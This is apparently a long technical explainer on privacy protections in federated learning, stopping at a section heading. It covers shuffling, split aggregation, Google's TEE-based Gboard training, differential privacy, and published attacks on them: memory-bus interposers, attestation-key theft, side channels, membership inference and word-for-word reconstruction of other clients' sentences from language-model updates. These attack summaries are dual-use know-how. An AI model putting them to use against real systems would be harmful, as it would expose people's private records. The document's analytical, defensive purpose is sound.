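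### Hiding the sender or scattering the update

Papernot mentioned encode-shuffle-analyse as a way to divide trust. It separates the contents of a report from the identity of its sender. The client encodes its report, removes unnecessary detail and encrypts it twice, first for the analyst and then for an intermediary called the shuffler. The shuffler removes the outer layer of encryption, strips out network addresses and arrival times, mixes the reports and forwards them in a batch. The analyst can read each report but does not know who sent it.

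Apple and Google's upload servers did a similar job before the aggregators added up the reports. Firefox also uses a relay, run by the internet company Fastly, to hide where some reports come from. Hiding the source works well for a short report such as "one alert displayed" but poorly for model updates, because an analyst who reconstructs a medical record from an anonymous update may find the patient's name in it.

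TRUDA, an IBM system described by Cheng and colleagues, splits each client's update among several aggregators that run inside secure hardware. The clients agree on a map that assigns each weight to one aggregator, and they shuffle the numbers within each piece using a secret order that changes every round. The aggregators average the pieces they receive, and the clients put the results back in order. Clients send each number only once, so the upload is no larger than in plain federated averaging, and the resulting model is the same.

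Each piece of an update contains real gradients, unlike a secret share such as 62, which is random. In the earlier example of a single neuron, an aggregator that received only the weight gradient of 1.5 and the bias gradient of 0.5 could still recover one entry in the record exactly, the 3.

Shuffling makes this harder by hiding which number is which, but the aggregator still sees the numbers themselves. It could test whether a certain record was in a client's data by calculating the record's gradient and looking for the same values in any order, at least if the client had trained on that record alone. Since all clients use the same order, the aggregator could also compare their pieces to find which clients have similar data.

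Cheng and colleagues tested TRUDA against three reconstruction attacks from 2019 and 2020, and all three failed. They also tried pieces containing 60% and 20% of an update, with and without shuffling. These attacks search for an input that reproduces the whole gradient, so they work much less well when part of it is missing. The tests provide little evidence about attacks that calculate entries directly from a few numbers. TRUDA also relies on clients being honest, because every client knows the secret order and a single dishonest one could give it to an aggregator.

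### Colluders, traffic and missing holders

| Design | Who can read one client's update | Size of the client's upload | If one holder disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers (Prio, DAP) | Both servers together | About the same as a plain update, plus a seed and any validity proof | No result until it returns |
| MOSAIC-FL | Any t clients that obtain the encrypted update | Up to about 55 times a plain update | Decryption continues if t clients remain |
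| VTSAFL | The holder of the master key, since t aggregators can open only the sum | Encrypted, with communication up to 50% lower than in an existing scheme | Decryption continues if t aggregators remain |
| Encode-shuffle-analyse | The analyst alone, though it needs the shuffler to learn who sent it | One encrypted copy | No reports arrive if the shuffler is missing |
| TRUDA | Each aggregator can read its own piece, and all of them with one client can read everything | Same as a plain update | Its part of the model misses the round |

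A server outage matters less when the results are not needed immediately. The COVID-19 aggregators exchanged signed messages through cloud storage, so one could go offline and catch up later. In training, a delay of a few hours would hold up every later round, because clients need the new model before they can continue.

Two-server sharing suits phones best, because they upload once and hold no keys for anyone else, but it needs two organisations that users can trust not to collude. Hospitals can avoid relying on outside operators by holding the key themselves, as in MOSAIC-FL, but their uploads are then larger and enough of them must be online in every round.

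## Secure hardware that releases keys only to approved programs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from everyone else who uses the machine, including its operator. TRUDA's aggregators ran inside TEEs as an extra safeguard. A TEE can also hold decryption keys and release them only to particular programs.

Google now trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, in this way. Daly and colleagues announced the system on 2 October 2026. Previously, each phone trained the model on its own data and uploaded an update. Now each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it to Google's servers, which do the training.

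### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Google's system uses AMD and Intel server chips whose TEEs isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can normally read everything inside them. *SNPGuard* (2024) explains how AMD's version, SEV-SNP, prevents this. A security processor on the chip creates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine, and the chip encrypts the machine's data before writing it to main memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data. Other controls stop the hypervisor from changing the data.

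Before a phone sends data to a TEE, it also needs proof, called attestation, of which program is running there. The chip computes a hash of the software that the virtual machine starts with. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chip then signs the hash with a key derived from secrets stored in its circuits, and certificates from the manufacturer show that the signature came from a genuine chip. The signature also covers a public encryption key that the program generated, which the phone can use to encrypt its data so that only this program can read it.

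The hardware hashes only the first piece of software to load. *Confidential Federated Computations* describes how that piece hashes the next one, and so on through the operating system to the application. Google kept the first piece small enough for one expert to audit. The phone compares all the hashes with values it already accepts.

A hash is of little use to outsiders unless they can connect it to readable code, so Google publishes the source code with build instructions. Anyone who follows the instructions should get a program with the same hash.

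### From the phone to the trained model

The keys belong to a key management service that runs in TEEs. Every upload is tied to an access policy, a document that names the programs allowed to process it. Training goes through these steps:

1. **Publication.** Google signs the key service's software and the access policy and enters both in a public transparency log. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence.
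2. **Checking.** The phone downloads the policy, the key service's attestation and its public key. It checks the attestation, along with proofs that the software and the policy are both in the log.
3. **Encryption.** The phone encrypts its training data so that only the key service can unlock it, and binds the policy to the encrypted data. If someone substitutes another policy, decryption fails.
4. **Upload.** Google stores the encrypted data. The phone has nothing more to do.
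5. **Key release.** Google later starts a training program in a TEE. The key service checks the program's attestation against the policy and sends it the decryption keys only if they match.
6. **Training.** The program can share the work among other TEEs after checking their attestations too.
7. **Output.** The program adds noise for differential privacy and releases the model.

Without the log, Google could show auditors one policy and send phones another. An independent non-profit operates the log, so Google cannot secretly rewrite it.

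The policy contains the full Python code of the training program and the hashes of the software that runs it, so publishing the policy also publishes the program. The program can still load unpublished settings while it runs, and auditors have to judge from the code whether those settings could weaken the privacy guarantee.

The hardware enforces the list of approved programs, but it cannot check whether those programs protect people's data. Daly and colleagues leave that protection to the program's author. Their paper includes a sample program, meant only to illustrate the interface, that adds up numbers from phones and releases the total plus a random whole number between −10 and 10. The sample shows no cap on what one phone can contribute, so a phone that sent 1,000 would stand out despite the noise.

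The key service also records what each program has released. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can resume only from round 200 or later. Otherwise Google could produce the round-200 model repeatedly with fresh noise and average the copies until the noise cancelled out. The service keeps these records in the same memory as the keys, so restarting the whole service to erase the records would also erase the keys. Google Parfait's *Confidential Federated Compute*, the project's code repository, warns that a restart makes the uploaded data permanently unreadable.

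Keys also expire. With a 30-day limit, for example, a program that starts after six days of collection has 24 days to finish. This limit is weaker than the others because a TEE has no trustworthy clock. The key service takes the time from Google's own machines and ensures only that it never runs backwards, so Google could slow the clock after an upload and keep the data readable for longer.

### Whether this is still federated learning

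Federated learning began as a way to avoid collecting raw data, but Google now collects it in encrypted form. The data's protection now depends on control over the keys and the code rather than on where the data is kept.

Google moved the training to its servers because phones limit the size of the model and are hard to coordinate. Using TEEs did not require this move. Meta's Papaya system computes gradients on phones and uses Intel TEEs only to combine them, and *Confidential Federated Computations* describes a similar option.

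The definition of federated learning that Kairouz and colleagues proposed in 2019 would exclude the new system, because it required each client's raw data to be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a definition that does not require the data to stay local. Several clients still solve a machine-learning problem together while a service provider coordinates them. But a complete system should let clients keep "full control over their data", over which programs may use it and over how those programs anonymise the results. It should also give users appropriate transparency and control.

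There is a good case for the change, because local storage never guaranteed privacy. A server that receives plain updates can sometimes reconstruct the records behind them. Daly and colleagues add that calling a system federated has never been enough to describe its privacy properties. The new system also lets outsiders check what Google's servers do with the data, which they could not do before.

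The old definition had the advantage of stating a simple fact. If raw records never reach the server, a broken chip in the data centre cannot expose them directly. The new definition describes what a system *should* do, and Google's own system gives phone owners somewhat less than full control. They can opt out of training and inspect the published policies, but the 2024 paper aimed to let them make detailed choices about which programs to run. *Confidential Federated Computations* also left deletion of uploaded data to future work.

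Keeping the name "federated learning" is likely to mislead people. AEPD and EDPS count the absence of central storage among the main benefits of federated learning, and a hospital that reads "federated" will probably assume that its records stay in the building. The 2024 paper's own abstract introduces federated learning as a way to train a model without exchanging local data. The new system may well protect people better than plain federated averaging, but anyone who calls it federated learning should also say that the raw data leaves the device.

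### What Google gained

The first gain is that more phones contribute. Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese language model. Over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point to train with the old system, but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Most of the available phones that sent it nothing had no suitable data.

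Both training runs used 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions in each, or 19.5 million in total. On average, each contributing phone's data was used about 2.3 times in the old system, and each upload about 1.1 times in the new one. The less often training uses one phone's data, the less noise it needs for the same privacy guarantee. The new system can also space out the repeats evenly, because all the data is already on the server.

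Google then tested an English model on live keyboards, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model's privacy budget was 0.215 zCDP, a measure of how much a model could reveal about any one contributor, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. Lower numbers mean stronger privacy. Typing speed and the rate at which people corrected the keyboard's suggestions did not change noticeably. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Google tried only one training configuration for each model, so it may be able to improve these results.

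Google has not yet used the new system to train a model too large for phones. The largest it has trained there has 10 million parameters, and in 2024 Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million. They expect much larger models to need graphics processors with TEE features of their own.

### Who has to be trusted

If the system works as intended, Google has the encrypted data but cannot decrypt it alone. *Confidential Federated Computations* describes this as dividing trust between the chip maker and everyone who builds and runs the platform. The data should stay private as long as either the chip maker's guarantees hold or the rest of the platform is uncompromised. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier Google system with the same key service and assume that the chip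 maker and the service provider do not collude.

The chip maker has to be trusted because its certificates are the phone's only evidence that a TEE is real. A dishonest maker, or a thief with its signing keys, could certify an ordinary computer as a secure one.

Google also publishes the code, and the chip maker does not restrain it in that role. A phone checks that Google signed a policy and that the policy is in the log, but it does not assess the Python program inside. If Google published a program that released raw records, phones would send it their data and genuine chips would run it. Outsiders could discover this by reading the log, but they could not stop it. The design allows phones to require a second signature from an independent auditor, who could refuse to sign. As of March 2025, Google's production system did not use that option. Google also supplies the software that performs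 the checks on the phone, although it publishes that software's code.

The key service holds the keys to every upload that has not expired. Cheu and colleagues explain that it runs on several TEEs, which keep identical in-memory copies of a database containing the decryption keys and the records of past releases. The TEEs coordinate these copies with Raft, a protocol in which a majority of machines must agree to each change.

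This design protects the keys against loss but does not split them. Cheu and colleagues describe replication and do not mention secret sharing, so an attacker who could read one replica's memory would presumably get all the current keys. The majority rule would not prevent this, because the attacker would not need to change anything. Each replica holds a full copy of the keys, the arrangement most open to a breach in the earlier comparison of thresholds.

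*Confidential Federated Computations* proposes something closer to a threshold as future work. Several TEEs would jointly perform the key service's job without any of them having the whole key. They could sit in data centres run by different companies and use chips from different manufacturers, so an attacker would need to defeat more than one type of chip.

### Attacks through the memory slots

Researchers demonstrated several practical attacks on server TEEs in 2025. Two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to deterministic memory encryption, which always produces the same encrypted value for the same data at the same address.

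If a program writes each bit of a secret key to the same address in turn, every 0 travels to memory as one encrypted value and every 1 as another. An attacker who works out which value is which can read the key without breaking the encryption. TEE.fail records memory traffic and exploits patterns like this. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses point to the same physical memory, which lets the attacker bypass the isolation.

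Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix disclosed the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), their device costs less than $1,000 to build from off-the-shelf parts and extracts secrets from both technologies that Google uses, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the attacker needs physical access to the machine.

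The chip makers accept the finding but do not consider it their responsibility to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server chips and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. Intel had already taken this position on Battering RAM and a related attack called WireTap.

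Fixing this would require new hardware. An older Intel TEE for consumer PCs resisted this kind of attack by encrypting data differently on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a customer who mainly fears remote hackers, since a data centre has locks and guards, but less so when the TEE is supposed to restrain the company that runs the data centre. *Confidential Federated Computations* also excludes physical attacks, on the grounds that they need "a very high degree of sophistication" and have no known mitigation. The first reason looks much weaker now that the equipment for such attacks costs less than a phone.

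The most valuable thing for an attacker to steal is an attestation key, which can sign false reports and so makes it unnecessary to break into the key service. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that the TEE.fail attack extracted the complete key that an Intel TDX machine uses to certify its attestations. With such a key, a dishonest operator could run a fake key service on an ordinary computer and attach a signed report identifying it as the published one. Phones would then encrypt their data for the fake service. The operator could also read data that phones had already uploaded, by using a forged report to pose as an approved training program and collect the keys from the real service.

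Daly and colleagues published a sample policy that lists acceptable software and minimum firmware versions but does not name particular machines. If Google's production checks work the same way, a key stolen from one vulnerable chip could be enough to open everyone's data. A second key is meant to prevent this kind of single-point compromise.

### Attacks that need only software

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* shows that attackers do not always need physical access. On AMD's EPYC Milan processors, they can exploit a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run their own code on the security processor. They can then use weak access controls around the chip's fuses, which store permanent secrets, to extract the seed of its attestation keys. With that seed, they can derive the keys that sign the chip's reports, including, as the title suggests, a report that its firmware is up to date.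 The danger to Google's system depends on whether its phones and key service accept attestations from Milan chips.

Other attacks observe a program's side effects, called side channels. A hypervisor cannot read a protected program's memory, but it can see which areas of memory the program uses and how long each operation takes. *CounterSEVeillance* describes an attack in which a malicious hypervisor reads the processor's performance counters, which tally events such as instructions executed. The paper found that SEV-SNP exposes 228 kinds of event to the hypervisor. The attack extracted secrets from fully patched machines by following a program one instruction at a time.

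*SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source toolkit that records such traces on production AMD hardware and estimates how much a given program leaks. It is meant to help developers, who are responsible for protecting their programs because chip makers exclude side channels from their guarantees. Zhang and colleagues found existing defences either too specialised or too slow for practical use. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study of Intel TDX. Both papers have co-authors from Google, including Albert Cheu and Adrià Gascón, who also helped design Google's TEE platform.

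AMD advises developers to write programs whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets, which is hard for a system that runs whole machine-learning programs. Side channels threaten differential privacy as well as the keys, because a hypervisor that could infer the random noise a program added to a model could subtract it. *Confidential Federated Computations* reported no specific defences of this kind in Google's own programs, and Cheu and colleagues still described the problem as ongoing work seven months later.

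### Compared with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation and Google's TEE system fail under different conditions. The TEE system gives more protection against an honest-but-curious server. With secure aggregation, the server's operator learns the exact sum of the updates in every round, whereas the operator of the TEE system learns only results to which an attested program has already added noise.

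The TEE system also protects better against Sybil clients, which are fake clients controlled by one attacker. Secure aggregation cannot protect a real phone if a malicious server has grouped it only with fake clients. In the TEE system, the published program adds enough noise to protect each phone even in that case.

If the attacker can defeat the hardware, however, SecAgg protects data better than the TEE system. The attacker may need to compromise only one chip to break the TEE system, and then gets raw records instead of updates. Breaking SecAgg's masks takes many phones, 34 out of 100 in the earlier example with a malicious server.

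| | SecAgg | Google's TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the phone | A masked update | Encrypted training data |
| What the operator learns in normal use | The sum of the updates in each round | Only the results that the published program releases |
| What an attacker needs | The server and enough other phones, or enough fake ones | The key service's memory, a stolen attestation key, or a harmful program that Google has signed and published |
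| What the attacker gets | Individual updates, which may reveal records | The records in every upload whose key has not expired, or in later uploads to a fake key service |
| Proof of how the server processes the data | None | Attestation and public source code |

Google has also combined the two approaches. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, acknowledge that researchers will probably keep finding new side channels in TEEs. In their system, each phone sends a single encrypted message, and the server can add up the messages without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, which includes noise. The server's part of the protocol runs in a TEE, so phones can verify that it follows the published code. Someone who broke the TEE would still find no individual's data in its memory.

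This is a second key, since an attacker would have to defeat both the hardware and the committee. Google is introducing the method to measure how well classifiers work in SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features such as warnings about unwanted content. The method suits this job because the engineers need only totals. Gascón and Raykova are still looking for ways to extend it to other computations. Training a Gboard model in the new system requires a program that can read individual records, and only the TEE protects those records.

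## What the combined result still reveals, and how noise limits it

Split keys protect the inputs to a calculation, but somebody still gets the result. In secure aggregation the server reads the sum, and in MOSAIC-FL the hospitals decrypt each new model and keep a copy. The keyholders have agreed to release these results, so nobody has to steal a key to study them. Raising the threshold or adding servers does not limit what the results reveal about one person.

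### Testing whether someone took part

*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) gives an example in which several institutions use secure aggregation to find patterns in their donors' immune cells. The combined patterns fit these donors slightly better than they fit other people, so anyone who has the patterns and a person's cell data can measure the fit and guess whether that person was a donor.

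Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a person's record was in a dataset. Against a machine-learning model, the attacker submits the record and checks how confident the model is, since models are often more confident about records they were trained on. If everyone in the training data had heart failure, correctly guessing that someone was included also reveals their diagnosis.

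*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) points out that a pharmaceutical company could discover that some partner had trained on a particular sample, but not which partner, as long as all of them took part in every round. If a partner leaves and the company can no longer detect the sample in the next update, it knows the sample was that partner's.

Large language models are harder targets for membership inference. Attackers often train "shadow" models, imitations whose training data they know, to learn how members and non-members differ. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the size of large language models hinders this method, and that the way their training is initialised obscures individual contributions.

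Property inference attacks try to learn facts about a whole dataset, such as the share of patients who smoke. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) considers this a minor privacy risk because the facts concern groups. It makes an exception for a phone that holds only its owner's health measurements, since any fact about that dataset also describes the owner. Companies might also object to a competitor learning the make-up of their data, even if no individual is exposed.

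Secure aggregation does not always hide which client's dataset has a given property. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a server that follows the protocol and records which clients joined each round. Each round gives the server one equation, in which the known total equals the sum of those clients' unknown updates. After enough rounds with different groups, the server can estimate each client's average update. The paper reports that the server does better if it estimates only the few features its attack needs.

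### Text that comes back out of the model

A language model can also reproduce its training text. Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model across three clients. They prompted it with the openings of one client's texts and used a plagiarism detector to compare its output with another client's texts, excluding their openings. About 1.4% of prompts produced a match in a dialogue task, 0.8% in question answering and 0.05% in summarisation. A classification task produced none, partly because its outputs were too short for the detector.

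Federated training did not clearly reduce memorisation. The rate of matches with any client's text in the dialogue task was 4.0% with federated training and 3.4% with central training. For summaries, it was 0.4% with federated training and 0.6% with central training. The detector also counts paraphrases and similar ideas, so some matches may be ordinary phrases that many dialogues share. Prompts from the wrong client worked almost as well as prompts from the right one in the dialogue task, which fits that explanation.

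Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, report a much higher figure. Five clients fine-tuned models on Chinese legal documents, and one of them tried to extract names, addresses, birthdays and other personal details that appeared in another client's files but not in its own. It prompted the model with the words that preceded such details in its own files. Using three million prompts, each tried 15 times, it extracted up to 56.6% of the victim's 8,870 details.

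That figure overstates what federated training leaked. In one comparison, 4,611 of the 5,165 details extracted from the federated model were also extracted from the same model before federated training. In a test with fewer prompts, replacing the labelled details in the training data with asterisks only reduced the number extracted from 2,034 to 2,017. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' earlier training on the public legal documents. But they got similar rates from two models that had not been pretrained on such documents. Luck could also explain part of the result, because a century contains only about 36,500 possible birthdays and the largest attack made 45 million attempts.

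### How one client can read the others' sentences

A client can get much better evidence from the models it receives during training. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that an honest-but-curious client can reconstruct other clients' sentences word for word from two successive versions of the shared model.

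The attacker first works out the average gradient of everyone else. Suppose three clients have gradients of 5, 7 and 9 for one weight, and the learning rate is 0.1. The average is 7, so the weight falls from 1.00 to 0.30. Client 1 sees both values and reverses the calculation: (1.00 − 0.30) / 0.1 = 7. It then multiplies by three, subtracts its own 5 and divides by two to get 8, the average for the other two clients. In general, for c clients with an average gradient G, the attacker computes

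R = (cG − G_attacker) / (c − 1)

Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses only its own update and the models that every client receives. The rest of the attack is a loop:

1. **Find the words.** In many language models, a token's row in the input table has a non-zero gradient only if the token appeared in the training text. The attacker lists those tokens.
2. **Propose sentences.** It builds sentences from the list one token at a time. It favours tokens that make fluent text and whose gradients in the output table match the model's internal state at that point in the sentence.
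3. **Check them.** It calculates the gradient that each proposed sentence would have produced. If the sentence was in the training data, the gradients for its different tokens should all appear in R at the same scale. At least three tokens must agree, including one near the end.
4. **Subtract and repeat.** It removes the confirmed sentences' gradients from R, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find, and starts again. It stops when a pass finds nothing new.

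In one test on Pythia-160M, a small language model, R combined the gradients of four clients, each with 32 movie-review sentences cut to at most 16 tokens. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false ones. From company emails, the attack recovered names with phone numbers and a note about a doctor's appointment.

The new attack can handle more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, whereas DAGER cannot. It uses a wider layer of the network and needs to separate only the distinct tokens, however often each one occurs. With GPT-J-6B, whose embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, it recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences from an aggregate of 16 clients with 64 sentences each. This aggregate contained 16,384 tokens, four times DAGER's limit.

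The attack works fully only on models such as Pythia and GPT-J, in which each block runs its attention and feed-forward parts in parallel. GPT-2 runs them in sequence. A reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences from GPT-2 across all the tests, of which 38 were correct. It recovered 7 of 32 sentences from Mistral-7B, a larger model that also runs them in sequence.

Combining more sentences still offers some protection. Recovery from Pythia-160M fell to about 42% when the aggregate contained 512 short sentences, and approached zero in the largest aggregates. Long sentences also caused errors. In a test on emails, only 80% of the accepted sentences were correct at a limit of 64 tokens, and 66.7% at 96 tokens, although the paper's abstract states 100% precision. The attack recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, an update rule that distorts the relative sizes of the gradients,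 but Shrikanth and colleagues did not adapt the attack to it.

Clipping, which shrinks large gradients, made no difference. This makes sense because clipping changes only a gradient's scale, which the attack estimates for each sentence anyway. Random noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested. However, mild noise also stopped DAGER but not TIGER, so this result does not show how much noise would stop a better attack. Establishing that requires a guarantee that does not depend on the method of attack.

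### Differential privacy

Larger groups do not provide such a guarantee. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) notes that average leakage from a securely aggregated sum falls as more users join, but an unusual user could still be exposed. Differential privacy covers the worst case. A randomised training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

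Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy budget ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 1, a result that has a 1% chance without a certain patient's record can have at most about a 2.7% chance with it (1% × e^ε), plus δ, a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Lower values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

The differential privacy guarantee still holds if someone analyses the result further or combines it with other information. But each release adds to the total privacy loss, and federated learning normally releases a model to the clients in every round. By the simplest accounting, 100 rounds with ε = 0.1 each give a total ε of 10. Tighter methods, such as the zCDP measure that Google uses for its keyboard models, give lower totals.

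Protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers a record or a person. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) surveyed 22 systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy and found that only about a quarter protected whole users. If a patient has ten records and the guarantee for each is ε = 1, the patient's ε can be 10. Including the patient's data could then change the probability of a result by a factor of 22,000, which is hardly any protection.

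Training reaches the guarantee in two steps. It first clips each gradient g to a maximum length K:

g ← g · min(1, K / ‖g‖)

A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so a limit of K = 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). Clipping caps how far one record can move the sum, which determines how much noise is necessary, but it doesn't hide anything by itself. To protect a whole user, the client clips its entire update instead of each record's gradient. The second step adds random noise, usually from a bell curve with a standard deviation proportional to K. A low K slows learning, but a high one requires more noise. In one of Capano and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 17 percentage points lower with a K of 0.5 than with 0.3.

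In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that this works. They ran a membership attack on models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When allowed to misidentify 0.1% of non-members as members, the attack correctly identified 1.14% of members in a model without differential privacy, but only 0.09% in one with ε = 2, which is no better than guessing.

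### Three places to add the noise

A trusted party can add noise once to the total, each client can add enough noise to protect itself, or each client can add a small share of the noise inside secure aggregation. Suppose 100 clients hold numbers between 0 and 1 and want to publish the average, and the chosen ε and δ require noise with a standard deviation of 4.

- **At a trusted point.** One party adds the noise to the sum. Dividing by 100 leaves a typical error of 0.04 in the average.
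- **At each client.** Nobody else has to be trusted, so every client adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 before it sends anything. Variances add up, so the sum has a variance of 100 × 16 = 1,600 and a standard deviation of 40. The average has a typical error of 0.4, which makes it nearly useless for numbers between 0 and 1.
- **Spread over the clients.** Each client adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.4. The sum has a variance of 100 × 0.16 = 16 and a standard deviation of 4, so the error is again 0.04. One client's noise is too weak to protect it, but secure aggregation hides its individual update.

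With n clients, noise at each client therefore makes the error √n times as large. Capano and colleagues mention a Google system of this kind that missed a signal common to a million users despite billions of reports. More clients can make up for the noise, as Gilbert argued when proposing that clients add enough noise to defeat known reconstruction attacks without relying on secure aggregation. In this example, getting the error back to 0.04 would take 10,000 clients, which is realistic for phones but not for hospitals.

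Spreading the noise across clients suits SecAgg because the server sees the sum as soon as the masks cancel, before it could add noise itself. The masks require whole numbers, but ordinary bell-curve noise is continuous. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) solves this with a whole-number version of the noise. This method nearly matched the accuracy of centrally added noise while using fewer than 16 bits per value.

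The party trusted to add the noise can be separate from the server that reads the result. Capano and colleagues describe a division of duties in which one server adds noise to an encrypted sum and others decrypt it. The server that knows the noise never sees the result, so the servers can't subtract the noise unless they collude. Several servers can also generate the noise jointly so that none of them knows it, but this made a round of federated training about twelve times slower in Capano and colleagues' tests.

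They also compared accuracy on two sets of small images, handwritten digits and clothing, with 100 clients per round and ε = 1:

| Source of the noise | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 92.3% | 85.4% |
| One noise term added to the total | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Shares from clients, half of whom may collude | 80.0% | 69.5% |
| Shares from clients, all but one of whom may collude | 15.2% | 13.1% |
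| Each client protects itself | 39.6% | 16.7% |

### When part of the noise is missing

Shared noise protects the clients only if enough of it stays in the sum. If 30 of the 100 clients drop out before uploading, 70% of the variance remains and the standard deviation falls to 84% of its intended value. In the standard formula for this kind of noise, ε is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so ε rises by about 20%.

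Dishonest clients have the same effect. They can leave out their noise, which the server cannot detect because the masks hide each upload. They can also add it as agreed and subtract it from the published result, since they know what they added. If half the clients pool their noise values and subtract them, ε rises by 41% for the rest. If 99 of them do, only its own share of the noise protects the last client, and its ε is ten times the intended value.

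The remedy is for everyone to add more than an equal share. To allow for t colluders and s dropouts among n clients, each client adds noise with a variance of at least

σ² / (n − t − s)

where σ² is the variance that the sum needs. With 20 colluders and 30 dropouts, each of the 100 clients adds a fiftieth instead of a hundredth. If all of them turn out to be honest and stay online, the sum has twice the necessary variance. This is why the table shows lower accuracy when the clients prepare for more colluders. Capano and colleagues found that most systems that add noise during federated training make no allowance for collusion, so their stated ε holds only if nobody subtracts any noise.

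Another solution is to keep clients from knowing their own noise. Each client receives several encrypted noise values that others have generated and picks one without being able to read it. The extra messages create a lot of communication overhead, and the systems in the survey that do this add noise only once, to the finished model.

A dishonest client may also want to distort the result. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) studies surveys in which each client adds noise to its own answer. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that a client followed the procedure without revealing the client's data. But the client can still look at its noisy answer and drop out if it dislikes the result. Restricting dishonest clients to this choice reduces the error they can cause by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of possible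 answers. The checks took less than half a second per client on average.

### Proving that the noise was added

The operator of a trusted server has a reason to add too little noise, because less noise makes a better model. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that the operator trained the model honestly, but Ge and colleagues report that these proofs can slow training more than a thousandfold, even for models with 10 million parameters. Running all the training inside a processor's TEE also provides proof, but it made training 8 to 9.2 times slower in their tests on language models. These models need graphics processors (GPUs), many of which have no TEE.

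Ge and colleagues therefore divided the work between an ordinary GPU, which computes and clips the gradients, and a TEE on the main processor, which keeps the official copy of the model, generates the noise and applies each update. The TEE also repeats the GPU's work on randomly chosen steps and compares the results. Attestation lets an auditor confirm that the TEE runs the published checking program. This arrangement increased the training time of language models by 4.4% to 14.9%.

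If the TEE checks each step with probability p, it detects at least one of M false steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. When p is 5%, that probability is 92% for 50 false steps but only 23% for five. Honest answers also differ slightly because the two processors round numbers differently, so the TEE tolerates small differences. To stop a cheat from hiding many small changes within that tolerance, the TEE adds up the differences it finds and aborts if the total gets too large.

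The design allows a few false steps on the grounds that a company would gain little from them. Ge and colleagues tried three ways of steering the private model towards one trained without noise. With 50 false steps, at most 1% of the total, performance improved by less than one point on five of six tasks and by 2.3 points on the sixth. Membership attacks worked no better than before.

An attacker who wants to expose one person could do far more damage. With N records and M false steps out of T, the worst-case budget ε′ is approximately

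ε′ / ε ≈ √(1 + (M / T)(4N² − 1))

For 1,000 records and 1% false steps, ε rises by a factor of about 200, so a promised ε of 2 becomes 400. Ge and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely from a company that mainly wants a better model. That is reasonable in their setting, where the company already holds the records, but the argument is weaker in federated learning, where the operator may have no way to get the records except by extracting them from the model.

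The GPU in this design also processes the records unencrypted, so Google could not use the design for data it has promised not to read. It would suit a hospital that trains on its own records and must convince its partners that it added its share of the noise. If the TEE also masked the update before releasing it, the hospital would never learn its own noise and could not subtract it later. But the hospital would have physical access to the machine, and AMD and Intel do not protect their TEEs against physical attacks.

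## Aggregation rules that limit what one client can change

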